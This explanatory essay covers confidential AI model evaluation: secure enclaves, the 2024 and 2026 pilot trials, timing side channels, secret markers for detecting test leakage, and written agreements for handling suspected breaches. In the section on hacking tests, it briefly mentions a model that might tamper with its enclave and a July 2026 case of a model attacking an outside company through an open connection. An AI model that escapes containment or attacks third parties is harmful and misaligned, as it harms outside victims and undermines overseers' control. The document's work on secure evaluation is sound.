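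A hash identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what it does. The software's makers therefore have to publish the source code and make sure that every build of it produces an identical program. Anyone can then build the program and compare hashes, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Reviewing each other's code is difficult because the code may be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

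The lowest layers of software, inside the chip, remain closed to inspection, so both sides have to trust Intel or AMD. If the rest of the software is sound, whoever runs the machine could break the seal only with the chipmaker's help or by exploiting a flaw in the chip. Researchers have found such flaws in earlier enclaves.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for coordinating these steps, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute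 and 11 seconds (about 4%). Most of the rest was spent preparing and approving the test.

Two trials in 2026 used real secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was tested first by AVERI, a non-profit, and then by Singapore's AI safety institute, a government tester. AVERI used prompts that MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks, had never given to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore. In AVERI's trial, the model ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. The technical report does not give the number of prompts, the model's scores or the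 cost.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which the three wrote with the testers and others, supports a weaker claim. The testers could not inspect all of Google's code for running Gemini because some of it was proprietary, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild parts of the system software and compare hashes, because building them requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

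AVERI therefore had to trust Google, the company it was hiding its questions from, at several points where the method is supposed to replace trust. The 2024 trial kept the parties further apart, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the software, but it involved no real secrets. A test with real secrets on a third company's cloud would be more convincing than either of these.

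The trials also leave doubt about whether enclaves can handle the largest models. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The 2026 trials show that a commercial model can run in one, but the largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model's design. The paper on the pilots cites Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the loss of computing speed, which the pilots did not measure.

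Staff time seems to be the larger burden. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once. A permanent service could spare the two sides some of this work. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and lets anyone verify which versions of the model and software it has approved. Anthropic has published a technical approach to a similar system. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data.

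An enclave can also prove which model a tester examined. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public register, so that users can check they are using the model that passed. Such a check might have helped the British institute with GPT-5.5, because a hash covering the model's settings would have shown that the version it received differed from the one OpenAI meant to release.

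Hacking tests are harder to run in an enclave than lists of questions, because the model needs computers to attack. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model tampered with its own software. But that would not stop a model from attacking an outside company through an internet connection that testers left open, as happened in July 2026. The two sides could approve a monitoring program that runs inside the enclave and sends out only an alarm, though neither pilot report describes one.

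### What timing and volume still reveal

Whoever runs the machine can see when the enclave starts and stops and roughly how much encrypted data goes in and out. In the hypothetical two-week test described earlier, the developer could see the time and size of each of the 50,500 requests. If the tester instead uploads all its questions together and the model answers them inside the enclave, the developer cannot count the attempts or see which ended early.

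The developer can still roughly estimate the test's size from how long the machine runs. If the machine can write 1,000 words a second and runs for five hours (18,000 seconds), the model has written at most 18 million words. The developer cannot tell whether it wrote 18,000 answers of 1,000 words or 180,000 answers of 100 words. A tester could hide even the total by adding dummy questions until every run lasts equally long, but it would have to pay for the extra computing.

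This protection weakens if a hacking test's mock network is outside the enclave. Each command and reply then crosses the boundary, so the developer can count the encrypted messages much as it could count ordinary requests. Putting the mock network inside would prevent this but require a larger enclave.

A machine's power use and the exact timing of its work can reveal more. Tlaie and Farrell think only the most capable adversaries would attempt attacks that use this information, mainly to steal a model. A developer that owned the machine would have the physical access these attacks require, but it would have to spy on the tester deliberately, whereas ordinary logs collect data by default. The preparations for an enclave test may reveal more than any of this, because the developer reads whatever code the tester has not blacked out and can learn the form of the real questions from the fake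 ones.

### How a tester could check a promise not to log

An outside auditor could send uniquely worded requests from an account with logging switched off, then search the developer's storage, backups and error reports for those words. The auditor would also need to find out who can switch logging back on. Such an audit could catch mistakes, including copies the developer did not know it had, but it could miss a system that nobody mentioned to the auditor or a change made after the visit. Tlaie and Farrell recommend logs that nobody can alter, which would let an auditor check months later who had done what, as long as the system had recorded the change.

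Verified software lets a tester check, before sending any questions, whether the program that receives them will store them. The developer would run that program in an enclave and publish its source code. If the published code stores nothing and its hash matches that of the running program, the tester knows that this program is not keeping its questions. Unlike an audit, the check can be repeated for every test. It can miss flaws in the program or the chip, and it does not cover records that other machines make of the traffic. It also fails if outsiders cannot inspect and rebuild all of the software, as in the 2026 trials.

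A tester can also plant secret markers in its questions and check later models for them. For instance, it could invent 40 facts, such as the name of a fictional company's founder, and write two equally plausible versions of each. For each fact, it tosses a coin to decide which version to put in the test and keeps the other secret. A year later, it asks the developer's new model to choose between the versions. A model that has never trained on the test should pick the planted version about 20 times out of 40, and would pick it 30 times or more in only about one in 900 trials.

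A high score would be strong evidence that the questions had reached the training data, but the tester's own staff might have leaked them. Giving each developer a different set of markers would narrow down the source. A normal score would prove much less, because a model may not retain a fact that appeared only once in its training data, and a developer could have removed the odd names. The developer could also have read the questions and written similar ones without training on the originals. Each marker works only once unless the tester can ask about it privately, because the later question reveals both versions.

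Audits and markers are better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones. Verified software is harder to cheat, but a developer has to redesign part of its service to offer it.

### What a written agreement has to settle

Even after verifying the software, a tester needs to know what will happen if the developer suspects it of wrongdoing. The 2009 terms for RDINet left that question open. The CIA's Accountability Board named four subjects for future agreements to settle, all of which also matter in a model test. The board wanted every officer involved to be briefed on the terms.

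The Board noted that people had often cited the committee's work product as protected, although the two sides had never clearly defined it. An agreement to test a model should list the questions, answers, scores and test code as the tester's property. It should also cover metadata, which the developer needs for security but could use to study the test.

If an AI company followed the Board's advice to separate operations from oversight, the people who train the model or manage the tester's account would not be allowed to decide whether to open the tester's records.

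Incident reporting terms would specify who calls whom and how soon. The Board advised the CIA to consult its own congressional affairs office in any similar case. A developer would do better to call a named person at the testing institute, because its own staff cannot tell which requests were genuine.

The Board's advice is weakest on accountability. It wanted the Inspector General, the Office of Security and the Counterintelligence Center to keep copies of the agreement, but all three are part of the CIA, and the Board did not propose an outside arbiter. A developer and a tester that distrust each other need someone independent to settle their disputes.

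The terms also need updating. The Inspector General highlighted three incidents in 2009 and 2010 that could have prompted the CIA and the committee to refine the rules, but the Board could find no updated agreement, only a summary under which CIA officers were to consult Senate staff before removing documents. The Board recommended quarterly reviews, but a model test may last only days, so the two sides should review its terms after each test and each incident.

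### A suspected breach under such an agreement

In this invented example, a developer encrypts the text of a government institute's test, and an outside firm holds the key. The system locks each request separately. The two sides have also named an arbiter with the necessary security clearance. They have agreed on these rules:

| Record | Who may open it | On what ground | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
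| Metadata | The developer's security team | An alarm or a reported theft | The institute's contact hears within an hour |
| The institute's own transcripts | The institute's security staff | A call from the developer | The developer learns which requests were genuine |
| Locked text of requests the institute disowns | Two named members of the developer's security team | The institute's written statement that it did not send them | The institute and keyholder receive the findings, as does a regulator if the rules require it |
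| Locked text of any other request | The arbiter's experts | Evidence of specific misuse | Both sides receive the arbiter's finding, without the text |

At 2 a.m. on the third day, an alarm shows that the institute's account is sending requests from an unfamiliar address at 10 times the usual rate. The developer's duty engineer suspends the account, which doesn't require getting permission or reading the tests, and calls the institute.

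The institute compares the night's 5,000 request numbers with its own transcripts and finds 800 requests that it did not send. It confirms in writing that these are not its own, and the keyholder unlocks only those. The developer's two reviewers read them and find that a thief was asking for help with a cyberattack. This gives the reviewers the text they need for an incident report, while the institute's own 4,200 requests stay locked. The developer issues a new login and extends the test to make up for the lost time.

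The case is harder if the 800 requests came from the institute's own office and the developer suspects an employee there. The institute may insist that the requests were part of the test. The developer can keep the account suspended but cannot read the requests, so it has to take the metadata and a specific allegation to the arbiter. The arbiter's experts then read the requests and decide whether they fell within the agreed test. If the requests fell outside it, the developer also learns enough to contain the damage.

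This procedure is slower than letting the developer look for itself, and a false alarm could make a tester lose a day of a short test. A developer with a legal duty to report crimes might also have to act before the arbiter finishes. But suspending the account stops the immediate danger, so the developer can usually wait for an answer.

Similar terms on RDINet would have let the CIA ask an arbiter whether the Panetta Review was on the committee's drive, without searching the staff's e-mails. The arbiter could also have asked the staff how they had obtained the review, which the CIA never asked them.
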